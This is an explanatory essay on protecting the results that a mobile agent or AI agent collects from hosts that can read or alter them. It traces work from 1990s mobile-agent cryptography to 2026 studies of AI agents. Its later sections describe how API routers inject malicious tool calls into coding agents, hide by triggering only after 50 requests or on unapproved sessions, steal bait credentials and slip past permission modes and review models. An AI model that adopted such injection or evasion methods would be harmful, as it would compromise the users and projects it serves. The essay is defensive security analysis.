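# Protecting an AI agent's collected results from the host that runs it

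## Mobile agents, their hosts and the results they carry

A mobile agent is a program that stops running on one computer, travels across a network and resumes on another. Researchers and companies built dozens of systems for such programs in the 1990s and soon ran into a security problem. When an agent gathers information on other people's machines, the owners of those machines can read, change or delete whatever it has gathered. People who run AI agents on computers they do not control now face the same problem.

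The originator is the person or organisation that sends the agent out and receives its results. The host is the computer that runs the agent, together with whoever controls that computer. A partial result is one item of data that the agent gathers before finishing its task, such as a price from one shop.

### Code that moves with its memory

*Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as code plus state. The code is the list of instructions, and the state is everything that changes as they run: the values of variables, the program counter that marks the next instruction, and the stack that keeps track of unfinished procedures.

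Systems differed in how much of an agent's code and state they moved. A Java applet, a small program that a web browser downloads, brings its code but no state. Aglets, a system from IBM Japan, also moved the variables, but not the program counter or stack. Telescript, a commercial system from the company General Magic, moved the code and all of the state. White, who designed Telescript, explains in *Mobile Agent White Paper* (1996) that an agent moves by executing a single instruction, "go", with a ticket naming its destination. If the trip succeeds, the next instruction in the program runs on the destination computer.

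The division between code and state matters for security because the code can stay the same throughout the journey, so the originator can finalize it before departure and check it on return. The state, which includes the partial results, has to change at every stop.

### Why people wanted them

White's main argument concerned slow and costly networks. Suppose a user wants to delete every file more than two months old from a server. Usually, the user's computer requests a list of files and then sends a separate command to delete each one. Every request needs a reply, so deleting n files takes 2(n + 1) messages, or 102 for 50 files. An agent needs one trip to the server, where it finds and deletes the old files.

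The second attraction was that the user could disconnect while the agent worked. A home computer often shared one telephone line with the family's calls, and White proposed that it connect only to send the agent and to take it back. Gray, Cybenko and colleagues built a version of this at Dartmouth College and described it in *Mobile Agents* (2000). Their agent searched collections of technical reports. If the user had a workstation on a fast network, the agent usually stayed there. If the user had a laptop on a modem or wireless link, the agent moved to a machine on the permanent network and kept working even when the laptop lost its connection.

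Shopping and search combined both advantages. *Itinerant Agents for Mobile Computing* (Chess, Grosof and colleagues, 1995) describes agents that would roam from server to server, perhaps collecting information from all of them. In one of White's scenarios, a man wants a particular camera, and there are about 25 shops within 20 miles. His agent looks up the shops in a directory, visits each shop's computer, remembers a shop only if its price is among the three lowest so far, and reports back within 15 minutes.

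Very little of this reached ordinary users. Gray and colleagues, who favoured mobile agents, conceded that no single application required them. Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007), in *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, cite a census of 72 mobile agent systems in 2000 and find virtually no real-world use. They call security arguably the primary reason, though they warn that their paper, written from experience in the field, is largely opinion. They also blame complexity and poor performance, because an agent that collects data grows at every stop and can use more of the network than plain requests would. Still, two of the ten causes of failure that Vigna (2004) had listed earlier, in *Mobile Agents*, bear directly on collected results: mobile agents "can be brainwashed" and "cannot keep secrets".

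### Five air fares

The standard example of the problem is an agent that shops for air fares. *Home Sweet Home*, Yee's research page at the University of California, San Diego, describes a hypothetical agent looking for the cheapest flight from San Diego to Washington. One airline's server recognises the agent and changes the other airlines' prices in the agent's memory, so the agent returns recommending that airline.

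Suppose there are five airlines, and the agent visits them in order and records these fares:

| Airline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $420 | $380 | $450 | $400 | $390 |

Airline 2 has the best offer, at $380. When the agent reaches Airline 5, the four earlier fares are in its memory, and Airline 5 can make itself the cheapest by changing only Airline 2's fare, to $480. It could also delete Airline 2's offer, or read it and quote $379. Every airline would gain from altering its rivals' offers, but they don't all have the same opportunity. Airline 1 sees no earlier fares, and could interfere with later ones only if the agent came back or another airline helped.

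The example assumes that each airline tells the truth about its own fare. Farmer, Guttman and Swarup (1996) make the same assumption in *Security for Mobile Agents*, in a similar case with two airlines. They reason that an airline wants the customer's business and already quotes true fares by telephone. But the traveller cannot assume that an airline will take good care of a competitor's offer.

### Why the host has the upper hand

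An agent depends on software on the host, usually an interpreter, to carry out its instructions. The host's owner controls that software and can therefore watch every instruction, copy the agent's memory, change a value between two steps, or skip the instruction that would have detected the change.

The originator also cannot find out whether the interpreter is honest. Farmer and colleagues reject the obvious checks. A rival airline will not let a customer log in and inspect its server. A program sent to inspect the server would run on that server, which could tamper with it too. Sending test agents whose answers the originator already knows might expose a crude cheat, but a careful one would misbehave only in the rare cases where cheating benefits it.

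For the same reason, an agent cannot hide a key from its host. Most cryptography depends on a secret key, a number that the attacker does not know. The agent's code can use a key only if it is in memory in usable form, and the host can read that memory. As Farmer and colleagues put it, "Someone will peek." Encrypting the key does not help, because the agent would need a second key to decrypt it, and the host would have to hold that second key. Later researchers looked for ways around this limit, including keys that the agent erases after a single use and encrypted functions, which a host can compute without learning what the functions are.

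Jansen and Karygiannis drew the general conclusion in the NIST guide, Special Publication 800-19, that an agent cannot prevent a malicious host from tampering with its code, state or data, but can take measures to detect the tampering. The reason they give is that the originator cannot extend the trusted environment of its own computer to anyone else's. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle reached much the same position four years later in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* (2003). They compare the situation to encryption on a network, which does not stop anyone from listening but makes what they hear useless.

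According to Jansen and Karygiannis, nobody had a general way to detect changes that a host makes to an agent's state while running it, or to the data the agent produces there. The traveller is therefore more likely to catch Airline 5 altering Airline 2's fare than to catch it running the agent incorrectly. Detection is still useful because the traveller can discard a spoiled list and start again. Yee also points out that a contract forbidding tampering is of little use unless someone can tell when a host has broken it.

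An agent can also avoid the problem by returning to a secure central computer after every stop, as in Jumping Beans, a system that Jansen and Karygiannis mention. The fare agent could drop off each offer there before the next rival saw it. But the agent could no longer move freely between hosts, and if the secure computer is the traveller's own, that computer has to stay online, which was one of the things agents were meant to avoid.

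NIST withdrew Jansen and Karygiannis's guide on 1 August 2018, explaining in its notice that today's environment and technologies are significantly more complex than those the guide covered. The guide is therefore a historical document and should not be cited as current NIST advice. But NIST did not dispute the guide's conclusion about detection in the notice. That conclusion follows from the host's control of memory and would change only if something took that control away, as some newer processors try to do.

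### Four cryptographic tools

Most methods for protecting results combine four basic tools.

A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, often 256 bits. Anyone can compute it, but nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash. Suppose the traveller already holds H("Airline 2: $380") and the agent returns with "Airline 2: $480". The traveller hashes the returned text, gets a different value and knows that the text has changed. This works only if the host could not alter the original hash. If the agent carried the hash with the fare, Airline 5 could replace both.

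A message authentication code (MAC) closes that gap with a secret key. The sender computes a short tag, t = MAC(k, m), from the key k and a message m, and the receiver checks the tag by recomputing it with the same key. If Airline 2 and the traveller share k, Airline 2 can attach a tag to "$380", and Airline 5, which lacks k, cannot make a valid tag for "$480". But Airline 2 and the traveller can both make valid tags, so the traveller cannot use one to prove to a court what Airline 2 offered. If the agent computes the tags itself, k is in its memory, where the host can read it.

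A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps, and a public key, which the signer publishes. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The signer usually hashes the message and signs the hash. Farmer and colleagues describe an attack that a signature can stop, in which one airline changes an agent's order from two seats to 100 so that the agent fills a cheaper rival's plane with false bookings. If the traveller signs the agent's code together with the words "two seats" before departure, the rival can check the signature and refuse the altered order. The traveller's signature cannot cover the fares, because they did not exist when the agent left. Someone has to protect them along the way, and the agent cannot safely carry the traveller's private key to sign them.

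In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. This suits an agent because it needs to carry only the public key, which need not be secret. After visiting Airline 2, the agent encrypts "$380" with the traveller's public key and erases the original, so Airline 5 finds only data it cannot read.

Farmer and colleagues suggest that this also stops later hosts from meaningfully changing the results, provided that the first host supplied true data. That seems too strong. Airline 5 also has the public key, so it can replace the block with an encrypted "Airline 2: $480", and the traveller will decrypt it without noticing the change. Encryption keeps a fare private, but showing where the fare came from also requires a MAC or a signature.

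Encryption also prevents the agent from reading its own results. White's camera agent had to compare each new price with the three lowest so far, so it needed those prices unencrypted. An agent that encrypts every offer must carry them all back to the originator, who then compares them. This is consistent with Farmer and colleagues' independent conclusion that an agent should make its critical decisions only on neutral, trusted hosts.

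### An AI agent in the same terms

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot fetch a fare by itself. It needs a harness, which *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic (2026), defines as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. A tool is any function the harness can run for the model, such as a web search or a request to an airline's booking system. The model works in a loop in which it decides what to do, calls tools, receives the results and continues, according to a page on a talk about Anthropic's agent toolkit by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser. The harness records the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results in a transcript.

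| | Mobile fare agent | AI fare agent |
|---|---|---|
| What runs | The agent's code | The harness and the model it calls |
| What changes during the task | Variables, program counter, stack | The transcript and any saved files |
| How it reaches an airline | It moves to the airline's computer | A tool sends the airline a request |
| One partial result | A fare stored in a variable | A tool result containing a fare |
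| Who can alter earlier fares | Each later airline | Whoever controls the computer running the harness |

The two differ most in the last row. An AI agent of this kind stays in one place and sends out requests, so the five airlines never handle one another's offers. The operator of the harness now has the power they had. If the traveller runs the harness on their own laptop, there is no hostile host. If a travel site that earns commission from Airline 5 runs it, the site can do everything a dishonest airline could do to a mobile agent. When the model runs on another company's servers, that company also handles the text and could change it.

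Hiding a key from the host is no easier for an AI agent than for a mobile agent. The host can read the key in its own memory if the harness holds it, or in the plain-text transcript if it is in the model's instructions. Yee's brainwashing attack also applies almost unchanged. The model's only record of earlier steps is typically the messages that the harness sends it, so a host that edits an old message changes the history the model works from.

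The agent's collected results are mainly the tool results and the calls that produced them, since a fare of $380 means little without the airline, route and date that the agent asked about. They also include files that the agent downloads or saves. The model's notes, summaries and final answer are results in a weaker sense, because the model derives them from the rest. Suppose the travel site changes $380 to $480 before the model sees it, and the model then compares the five fares correctly and recommends Airline 5. A signature on that recommendation would still verify, so protection has to begin at the tool result, before the model reads it.

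Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the outside world when the task ends. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A traveller who doubts the transcript can check the reservation with the airline. A fare that the airline quoted last week and has since changed is harder to check, unless the airline kept a record of the quote or signed it at the time.

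## Listing what the host can do and what must be protected

A dishonest host can do more to an agent than change a rival's fare. *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 2000) defines an attack as any difference between what a host does and what a reference host, one that behaves as expected, would do with the same agent and resources. This definition includes honest mistakes and technical faults, which suits the originator, who usually cannot tell whether a wrong fare was intentional.

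Hohl sorted attacks into 12 areas, from spying on an agent's code to returning wrong results for its system calls. He warned that nobody has a complete list of the attacks within those areas. Most of the danger to an agent that collects results comes from eight acts by the host.

### Eight acts

The cases below return to the five airlines, where Airline 2 has the lowest fare, $380.

| Act | Example |
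|---|---|
| Reading | Airline 5 sees Airline 2's $380 and quotes $379. |
| Altering | Airline 5 changes $380 to $480. |
| Inserting | Airline 5 adds a second offer in Airline 2's name, for $480, so that the first looks out of date. |
| Deleting | Airline 5 removes Airline 2's offer. |
| Replaying an old state | The agent makes the same trip every week. Airline 5 puts back a copy of last week's results, when Airline 2 charged $450. |
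| Running the agent again on other inputs | Airline 5 runs several copies of the agent, quoting each a different fare, to find the highest fare it will accept. |
| Feeding it false data | The agent asks for today's date to check whether Airline 2's offer is still valid. Airline 5's computer gives a date next month. |
| Refusing to run it | Airline 5 shuts the agent down, and the traveller hears nothing. |

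A host can learn more than the fares an agent collects. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that a host that sees an agent communicating with a travel agent can infer that the agent's owner will probably be away from home soon, which a burglar could exploit. Encrypting the messages does not hide who is exchanging them.

Replay can also harm someone other than the agent's next reader. *Protecting mobile agents from external replay attacks* (Garrigues, Migas and colleagues, 2009) studies hosts that send the same agent to another computer several times, making it repeat part of its trip. If that part includes buying a ticket, the traveller may pay for several.

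Rerunning the agent is especially useful to a host when the agent is an AI model, because the model may answer differently each time. A travel site could run the model ten times on the same five fares and deliver the one transcript that recommends Airline 5, without altering a line of it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of cherry-picking among the powers of a malicious host.

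False data can come from the computer as well as from the airline's price list. Hohl includes the time and random numbers among the inputs that the host supplies. If an agent makes a secret key from a random number that the host chose, the host can make the same key.

### Seven properties

Researchers turned most of these dangers into requirements for the data an agent carries. Zhou, Onieva and Lopez list seven such requirements, from two earlier papers, in *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack* (2004). They call the originator S₀ and the hosts S₁ to Sₙ. Host Sᵢ makes an offer oᵢ, which becomes the encapsulated result Oᵢ after encryption, authentication or both. The agent returns to S₀ with the chain O₁, …, Oₙ.

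| Property | What it requires | Act it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data confidentiality | Only S₀ can recover the offers from the chain. | Reading the offers |
| Forward privacy | Only S₀ can learn from the chain which hosts the agent visited. | Reading the route |
| Forward integrity | A host compromised later cannot alter an earlier Oᵢ without detection. | Altering |
| Publicly verifiable forward integrity | Anyone can check that every Oᵢ is unchanged. | Altering, when someone besides S₀ has to notice |
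| Insertion defence | Nobody can add an offer to the chain without detection. | Inserting |
| Truncation defence | Nobody can remove an offer from the chain without detection. | Deleting |
| Non-repudiability | Sᵢ cannot deny having made oᵢ once S₀ has received it. | Denying an offer afterwards |

Non-repudiability matters after the agent has returned, if the traveller tries to book and Airline 2 denies having quoted $380. Airline 2's signature on the quote settles the dispute, but a MAC cannot.

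Public verification lets hosts detect damage to the chain before the agent returns to the traveller. If Airline 3 can check the chain when the agent arrives, it can refuse a damaged agent and the traveller can start again. Otherwise, the agent may carry a damaged list to every remaining airline before the traveller can check it.

Deletion is hardest to detect at the end of the chain. When each result contains a hash of the one before it, removing Airline 2's offer from the middle leaves a visible break, but cutting off the last three offers leaves a shorter chain that looks complete. This is why the property is named after truncation, and why so much of the effort in later designs goes into addressing it.

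None of the seven properties explicitly covers replay, but two measures defend against it. A host that restores a state from earlier in the same trip deletes everything the agent has collected since, so the defence against truncation applies. Detecting a state from last week's trip requires something that distinguishes one trip from another. Zhou and colleagues give every execution of an agent its own sequence number, which the originator signs together with the code. If a host replays last week's chain, the traveller can reject it because it carries last week's number.

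None of the seven covers a host that runs extra copies of the agent. Each copy is a separate execution, and the host can discard it without changing the chain of results that the agent carries home.

### What no seal can answer

A seal made on the host shows that a value has not changed since the agent sealed it. Suppose Airline 2's true fare is x = $380, but a travel site's computer gives the agent x′ = $480. The agent computes a tag t = MAC(k, x′) and sends home the pair (x′, t). The traveller finds the tag valid because $480 is what the agent sealed. The pair does not depend on x, so no calculation on it can reveal that the true fare was different.

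To detect the lie, the traveller needs information that the host could not have changed undetected. A second agent on another computer could ask for the same fare, or Airline 2 could sign its quote before the travel site receives it. A signature would stop the site from changing the fare. It would not help if Airline 2 quoted a fare it did not intend to honour, because a signature proves only who made a statement.

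Hohl found the same limit in checks on the agent's state. In state appraisal, the next host checks the arriving state against a set of rules, without seeing the inputs that produced it. His example is an agent that asks several shops for prices and keeps only the lowest. The host can alter the prices because nothing in the remaining state is inconsistent with the false ones. In a more demanding check, a trusted computer reruns the agent on the recorded inputs and compares the final states, but this still misses a host that lied about the inputs. Giving the trusted computer its own copy of the host's data would not solve the problem, because the data might be an entire database, it would have to come from the suspected host, and the copy would be out of date as soon as the host created something new.

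A host that refuses to run the agent leaves even less to check, since there is no result to seal. Hohl concluded that it seemed impossible to prevent a host from refusing to run an agent or giving false answers to its system requests. Grigor and colleagues, writing about AI agents 25 years later, likewise do not guarantee delivery, and their guarantees cover only results that eventually arrive.

The originator can notice a missing result if it knows what to expect. A traveller who chose the five airlines in advance will see that the fifth fare is missing. If a free-roaming agent chooses each stop from what it learned at earlier ones, the traveller has no list to check against. The traveller also cannot tell from a missing fare whether Airline 5 refused or its computer broke down. Cherry-picking exploits the same weakness, because a travel site that delivers one transcript out of ten is refusing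 to deliver the other nine.

### Who can tamper in three AI deployments

The eight acts remain available against AI agents, but the party able to commit them depends on where the harness and the model run.

In the first deployment, the traveller installs a harness on a rented cloud machine and calls the model company directly. The cloud company controls the physical computer, so it can in principle read or change anything in the harness's memory, as can an intruder who gains the same control. If a travel site rents the machine and runs the harness for the traveller, the site has the same power and a stronger motive to use it. Grigor and colleagues focus on this operator. They assume that the model company and the tool services behave properly, so the main targets are the prompts and the code connecting the tools. They also cite incidents in which developers impersonated their own supposedly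 autonomous agents for financial gain.

In the second case, the harness runs on the traveller's laptop but reaches the model through an API router, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to many model companies. People use routers to save money, to manage a single account, or to reach models that are hard to buy where they live. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that TLS, the encryption that protects web connections, ends at the router, which opens a second encrypted connection to the model company. Between the two connections, the router has the whole conversation in plain text, unless its operator confines that step to protected hardware, as the paper proposes.

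The agent's results pass through the router because the harness sends the earlier tool results to the model at each step. The router does not store them, but it could change a $380 fare to $480 on the way. The model would then recommend Airline 5 while the transcript on the laptop still showed the correct fare, and the traveller would probably blame the model for a careless mistake.

In the third deployment, the host is another company that runs both the model and the harness, so it controls everything. This is possible with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download and run. The host can edit the tool results, the instructions and the answer, and it can use a different model from the one it advertises.

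| Deployment | Who can read the results | Who can change the stored results | Who can change what the model receives or returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own harness on a rented cloud machine | Cloud company, model company | Cloud company | Cloud company, model company |
| Own laptop, model reached through a router | Every router on the path, model company | Nobody directly, though a router can insert a command that does it | Every router on the path, model company |
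| Open-weight model and harness run by someone else | That operator | That operator | That operator |

Substituting a cheaper model appears to be fairly common. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Llama, Meta's open-weight model, deviated from the published weights. The deviation alone does not prove dishonesty, because a company may have quantized the model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory, without considering it a different product.

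A provider can also substitute the model only some of the time, which *API-TAIL* (2026) describes as invisible in any single response. An auditor therefore has to send many requests. If the provider diverts a share ε of them and the auditor recognises each diverted reply with probability q, the chance of missing the substitution after m requests is roughly e^(−εqm). To keep that chance at δ, the auditor needs about m = ln(1/δ)/(εq) requests, the number that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses. For example, if the provider diverts 10% of requests and the auditor recognises half of the diverted replies, about 60 requests reduce the chance of a miss to 5%.

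Audits are less clear-cut in practice. *API-TAIL* tests a provider with 200 requests for less than $0.16. When 10% of requests went to a substitute, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. For each of the 26 honest services, at most 6.9% of audits raised a false alarm. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that agents are harder to audit. Serving software often discards the model's text when the model calls a tool, and hidden instructions from the provider can change the text enough to make an honest provider look dishonest. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the pattern of tool calls.

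These audits are useful for choosing a provider. But they estimate what a provider does across many requests, so the traveller cannot use them to find out which model compared these five fares.

### What 428 routers did

The best evidence that intermediaries tamper comes from Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

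*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the full paper's procedure. The researchers registered an account with each router and connected an agent to it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful commands could do no damage. The agent worked on realistic command-line tasks, and the sandbox executed every tool call that came back while recording network connections, file changes and unusual processes. A separate AI agent then reviewed anything suspicious. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

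| | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a bait Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a bait cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine routers, or about 2%, injected malicious tool calls, and 18 routers abused credentials. Two of the nine tried to avoid discovery. One behaved normally for its first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that were running commands without human approval, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both, so there may be others whose triggers the researchers never met.

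The 2% figure is not a reliable estimate for routers in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers. The study did not cover private routers that companies run for their own staff. It looked for malicious commands and stolen credentials, so a router that only changed an air fare would not have counted as malicious, and one that read everything but used none of it would have left no sign.

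Choosing a reputable router may not be enough, because routers buy access from other routers. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys and watched other operators build them into their own services. The decoys carried 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval. The users had chosen only the first router on the path and could not see the rest.

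In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) followed altered tool calls to their effect on a user's own project, which Liu and colleagues did not do. They tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand and tried each on three real programming tasks, making 1,200 runs for every configuration. To ensure that any difference came from the injection, they recorded the model's original replies and replayed them, changing one reply per run. The injections ranged in subtlety from replacing the whole reply to regenerating it word by word so that the explanation matched the malicious command.

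The agents blocked none of the injected calls, even under stricter permission settings. Claude Code's planning mode, for instance, is supposed to be read-only, but the harness enforced that rule through instructions to the model, and the router acted after the model had replied. Some agents ask a model to review risky commands, but those review requests went through the same router.

In Fu and colleagues' tests, adding a list of permitted websites and software packages blocked 31–44% of the malicious calls, depending on the type of injection. Liu and colleagues reported that a similar list blocked every attack in their benchmark, but an attacker who knew about the list could get past it every time. The two benchmark results probably differ because all of Liu and colleagues' samples fetched something from an unlisted site or installed an unlisted package, whereas a quarter of Fu and colleagues'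 samples only wrote faulty code. Fu and colleagues also tried a reviewing model that they contacted directly, without the router. It blocked 39–64% of the malicious calls, though about half of all the actions blocked by one reviewer were harmless.

The harness records the reply altered by the router in the transcript as if the model had written it. Sealing the transcript, even immediately and perfectly, would therefore preserve the altered reply.

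### Assumptions that have changed

Mobile agent researchers designed their protections for a traveller who was offline and an agent that moved among competing hosts. The protocol by Zhou and colleagues, for example, relies on the hosts being separate. Each host checks that the two hosts before it are different, and the protocol detects truncation as long as no more than two hosts collude. When one company runs every step of an AI agent's task, there are no different hosts to compare, and the company can truncate the results without another host's help.

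Other changes help the originator. A laptop that stays online can receive each result, or a hash of it, as soon as the agent obtains it, and the host cannot take it back. Services are also better able to vouch for their replies, because any website that uses TLS already has a certified key. But few use these keys to sign individual replies. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major model company that signed its tool calls.

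Repeating the work is now a less conclusive way to check it. *One Token Is Enough* cites research by Cai and colleagues showing that simple comparisons of model output fail because honest runs also produce different outputs.

| Common assumption for mobile agents | Typical AI agent in 2026 | Effect on protecting results |
|---|---|---|
| The originator is offline until the agent returns. | The originator is usually online. | It can collect results or hashes during the task, which makes later deletion easier to detect. |
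| Each host runs one step, and the hosts are often rivals. | One host often runs every step. | No independent host checks the earlier results, so defences that assume limited collusion lose their basis. |
| The same code and inputs produce the same state. | Model output may not repeat exactly. | A different answer on a second run does not prove tampering. |
| Hosts may have no certified keys, so the agent may have to seal results itself. | Many services can sign their replies, though few do. | Protection can begin before the data reaches the host. |

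## Sealing each result with a key that is then erased

An agent cannot hide a key from the host it is running on, but it can erase the key before moving to the next host. Yee developed this idea in the technical report *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, which he dates to April 1997 in *Bennet's Papers*. His method, the partial result authentication code (PRAC), gives each result a MAC made with a different key, which the agent erases after using it once.

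### One key for each stop

Gunupudi and Tate (2004), in *Performance Evaluation of Data Integrity Mechanisms for Mobile Agents*, set the method out in formulas. The traveller chooses a random key k₁, keeps a copy and puts k₁ in the agent. At host i, the agent takes four steps:

1. It tags the offer oᵢ with the current key: tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, oᵢ).
2. It stores the offer and the tag together as the encapsulated result Oᵢ = (oᵢ, tᵢ).
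3. It computes the next key: kᵢ₊₁ = h(kᵢ).
4. It erases kᵢ and travels on with kᵢ₊₁.

The function h is one-way, so anyone can compute h(k) from k but nobody can feasibly recover k from h(k). A cryptographic hash function will work. When the agent returns, the traveller applies h repeatedly to k₁ to get every later key, then recomputes the tags. The traveller therefore has to store only k₁, however many hosts the agent visits.

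The method provides forward integrity, so the first dishonest host on the route cannot change any earlier result without detection. That host can still read the earlier results, because a MAC does not hide the message. Honest hosts cannot check the earlier tags, because only the traveller can still compute the keys. Jansen and Karygiannis note that an agent could use digital signatures instead, which would let any host check the results.

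### Five airlines, one of them dishonest

Suppose Airline 3 is dishonest and the other four are honest. The agent arrives there with O₁, O₂ and the key k₃. Airline 3 wants to raise Airline 2's fare from $380 to $480. To do this undetected, it needs the tag MAC(k₂, "Airline 2: $480"). But the agent erased k₂ at Airline 2, and Airline 3 would have to reverse h to recover k₂ from k₃. If it changes the fare anyway, the traveller will find that the tag is wrong.

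However, Airline 3 can copy k₃ before the agent erases it, and then compute k₄ = h(k₃) and k₅ = h(k₄). It can use those keys if the agent returns to Airline 3 after visiting Airline 4, or if Airline 5 is an accomplice. In the second case, Airline 3 sends k₃ to Airline 5, which can rewrite the results from Airlines 3 and 4 once the agent arrives.

| Result | Key | Can Airline 3 get the key? | If Airline 5 colludes |
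|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1: $420 | k₁ | No | Safe |
| Airline 2: $380 | k₂ | No | Safe |
| Airline 3: $450 | k₃ | Yes, by copying it | Airline 5 can rewrite it |
| Airline 4: $400 | k₄ = h(k₃) | Yes, by computing it | Airline 5 can rewrite it |
| Airline 5: $390 | k₅ = h(k₄) | Yes, by computing it | Airline 5 can quote what it likes |

In this example the best fare survives because Airline 2 quoted it before the agent reached a dishonest host. Had Airline 4 been the cheapest, at $370, Airline 5 could have raised that fare to $480 and every tag would still have verified.

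Airline 3 does not need an accomplice if it invents offers. It can make up expensive fares for Airlines 4 and 5, tag them with k₄ and k₅, and send the agent straight home. The traveller might notice that the agent arrived from the wrong computer, but could not detect the forgery from the tags. Gunupudi and Tate find that PRAC provides forward integrity but does not protect against insertion or truncation.

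### Why erasing the key is not enough

Erasure fails against Airline 3 because the agent relies on the host to carry it out. A dishonest host can save a copy of the whole agent on arrival, before anything is erased. Erasure protects results only from a dishonest party who gets hold of the agent after an honest host, such as Airline 1 or 2, has erased the key.

Jansen and Karygiannis mention that the agent could carry a list of separate keys instead of computing each one from the last. This would not help with Airline 3, since the agent would arrive with k₃, k₄ and k₅ on its list. In both versions a host can get its own key and every later one, so the order of the visits matters. A dishonest Airline 1 could obtain all five keys, but a dishonest Airline 5 could obtain only its own. A traveller who doubts one airline should therefore send the agent there last, at least to guard against alteration.

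Gunupudi and Tate also describe a version for auctions, in which a host keeps its key so that it can replace its own bid on a later visit. This gives every bidder what Airline 3 had to steal. A host that keeps k₃ to revise its own bid can also compute k₄, and only its good behaviour stops it from revising the next bidder's bid.

PRAC took the least time overall of the four methods that Gunupudi and Tate tested, but they judged its security the weakest. They ran the tests on seven 2 GHz Pentium 4 computers, one of them acting as the originator, with agents that made between 19 and 538 visits. Compared with an unprotected agent, a method that chains each result to the next host's identity added about twice as much time as PRAC did, and its agents grew much larger as visits accumulated.

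### Encrypting very small results

Keeping the fares private also requires encryption, which can make small results much larger. Encrypting a message directly with a 1,024-bit RSA public key, a common size at the time, produces 128 bytes even if the message is only "$380". An agent that collected 1,000 one-byte survey answers and encrypted each separately would carry 128,000 bytes instead of 1,000.

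*Sliding Encryption*, by Young and Yung, addresses the case where a mobile agent or smartcard gathers small pieces of data in many places, for example in censuses, surveys and tallies. According to Jansen and Karygiannis, the agent encrypts each piece with a public key that it carries, and the output stays at an efficient size.

Sliding encryption protects only confidentiality. Any host can also encrypt with the public key, so Jansen and Karygiannis suggest adding an integrity check before the agent encrypts. With PRAC, the agent would tag "$380", then encrypt the fare and tag together. Airline 5 could no longer read Airline 2's offer, though it could still see that the agent was carrying data.

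### What Sanctuary needed to erase a key

Yee's group at San Diego built key erasure into a working mobile agent system. *Security in the Sanctuary System* (Hohlfeld, Ojha and Yee, 2002) describes its logging library, the Secret Decoder Ring. Each log entry contains data, a sequence number, a flag that marks the last entry before the agent leaves a server, and a tag that covers all three.

The library offers two ways to make the tag. The MAC version generates a stream of keys from a secret state and replaces that state as it produces them. This version also encrypts the entries, so a later host can neither change nor read them. The signature version uses a private key that changes at each server. It protects only integrity, but anyone can check the signature without a secret.

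The group had written the agent server in Java, which made erasing the keys awkward. Java manages memory automatically and may leave old copies of an object behind when it moves data, and the operating system may write a page of memory to disk. The programmer cannot reliably find and erase those copies. Hohlfeld and colleagues therefore wrote the cryptographic routines in C, where they could control the memory and keep the relevant pages off the disk.

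The agent computes k₄ at Airline 3 and must also send it safely to Airline 4. Sanctuary's servers sent the agent's keys over SSL, the forerunner of TLS, but first encrypted them with a temporary key, which they agreed on for each transfer using Diffie–Hellman key exchange. With SSL alone, someone who recorded the encrypted traffic and broke into Airline 4 a year later could use the airline's long-term key to decrypt the recording and recover k₄.

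A transfer that fails halfway can leave a host holding a key it should no longer be able to use. Suppose Airline 4 receives the new key but not the rest of the agent, which then has to continue from Airline 3. In the MAC version, the library can derive two independent keys from the old one, so it cancels the key that Airline 4 received and uses the other to record the failure. The signature version has only one way to derive the next key, so every later key is derived from one that Airline 4 already has. Hohlfeld and colleagues concede that the log is potentially insecure from that point, because a malicious Airline 4 could invent a false history for the agent.

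None of this engineering stops a host from copying the key while the agent is there. Hohlfeld and colleagues say that their scheme detects tampering if only one host on the route is malicious, but the agent must also not visit that host twice. They recommend stopping at trusted hosts along the way. The agent leaves the secrets needed for checking at a trusted host, visits a few untrusted ones and returns to have the results verified. It then learns about tampering before it bases further work on false results, and it can shorten its log before continuing.

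They also suggest placing a trusted host between two doubtful ones to make collusion harder. If an airline has copied its key, the trusted host would presumably also have to add a new secret, since the airline could otherwise compute the later keys.

### Audit logs, where the assumption holds

The same method works better on a computer that is not compromised at the start. It can protect an audit log, the computer's record of what has happened on it, from intruders, who usually want to remove the entries that show how they broke in. The computer uses a new key for each period of time instead of one for each host. For example, it seals Monday's entries with Monday's key and erases that key at midnight, so an intruder who breaks in on Tuesday finds only Tuesday's key.

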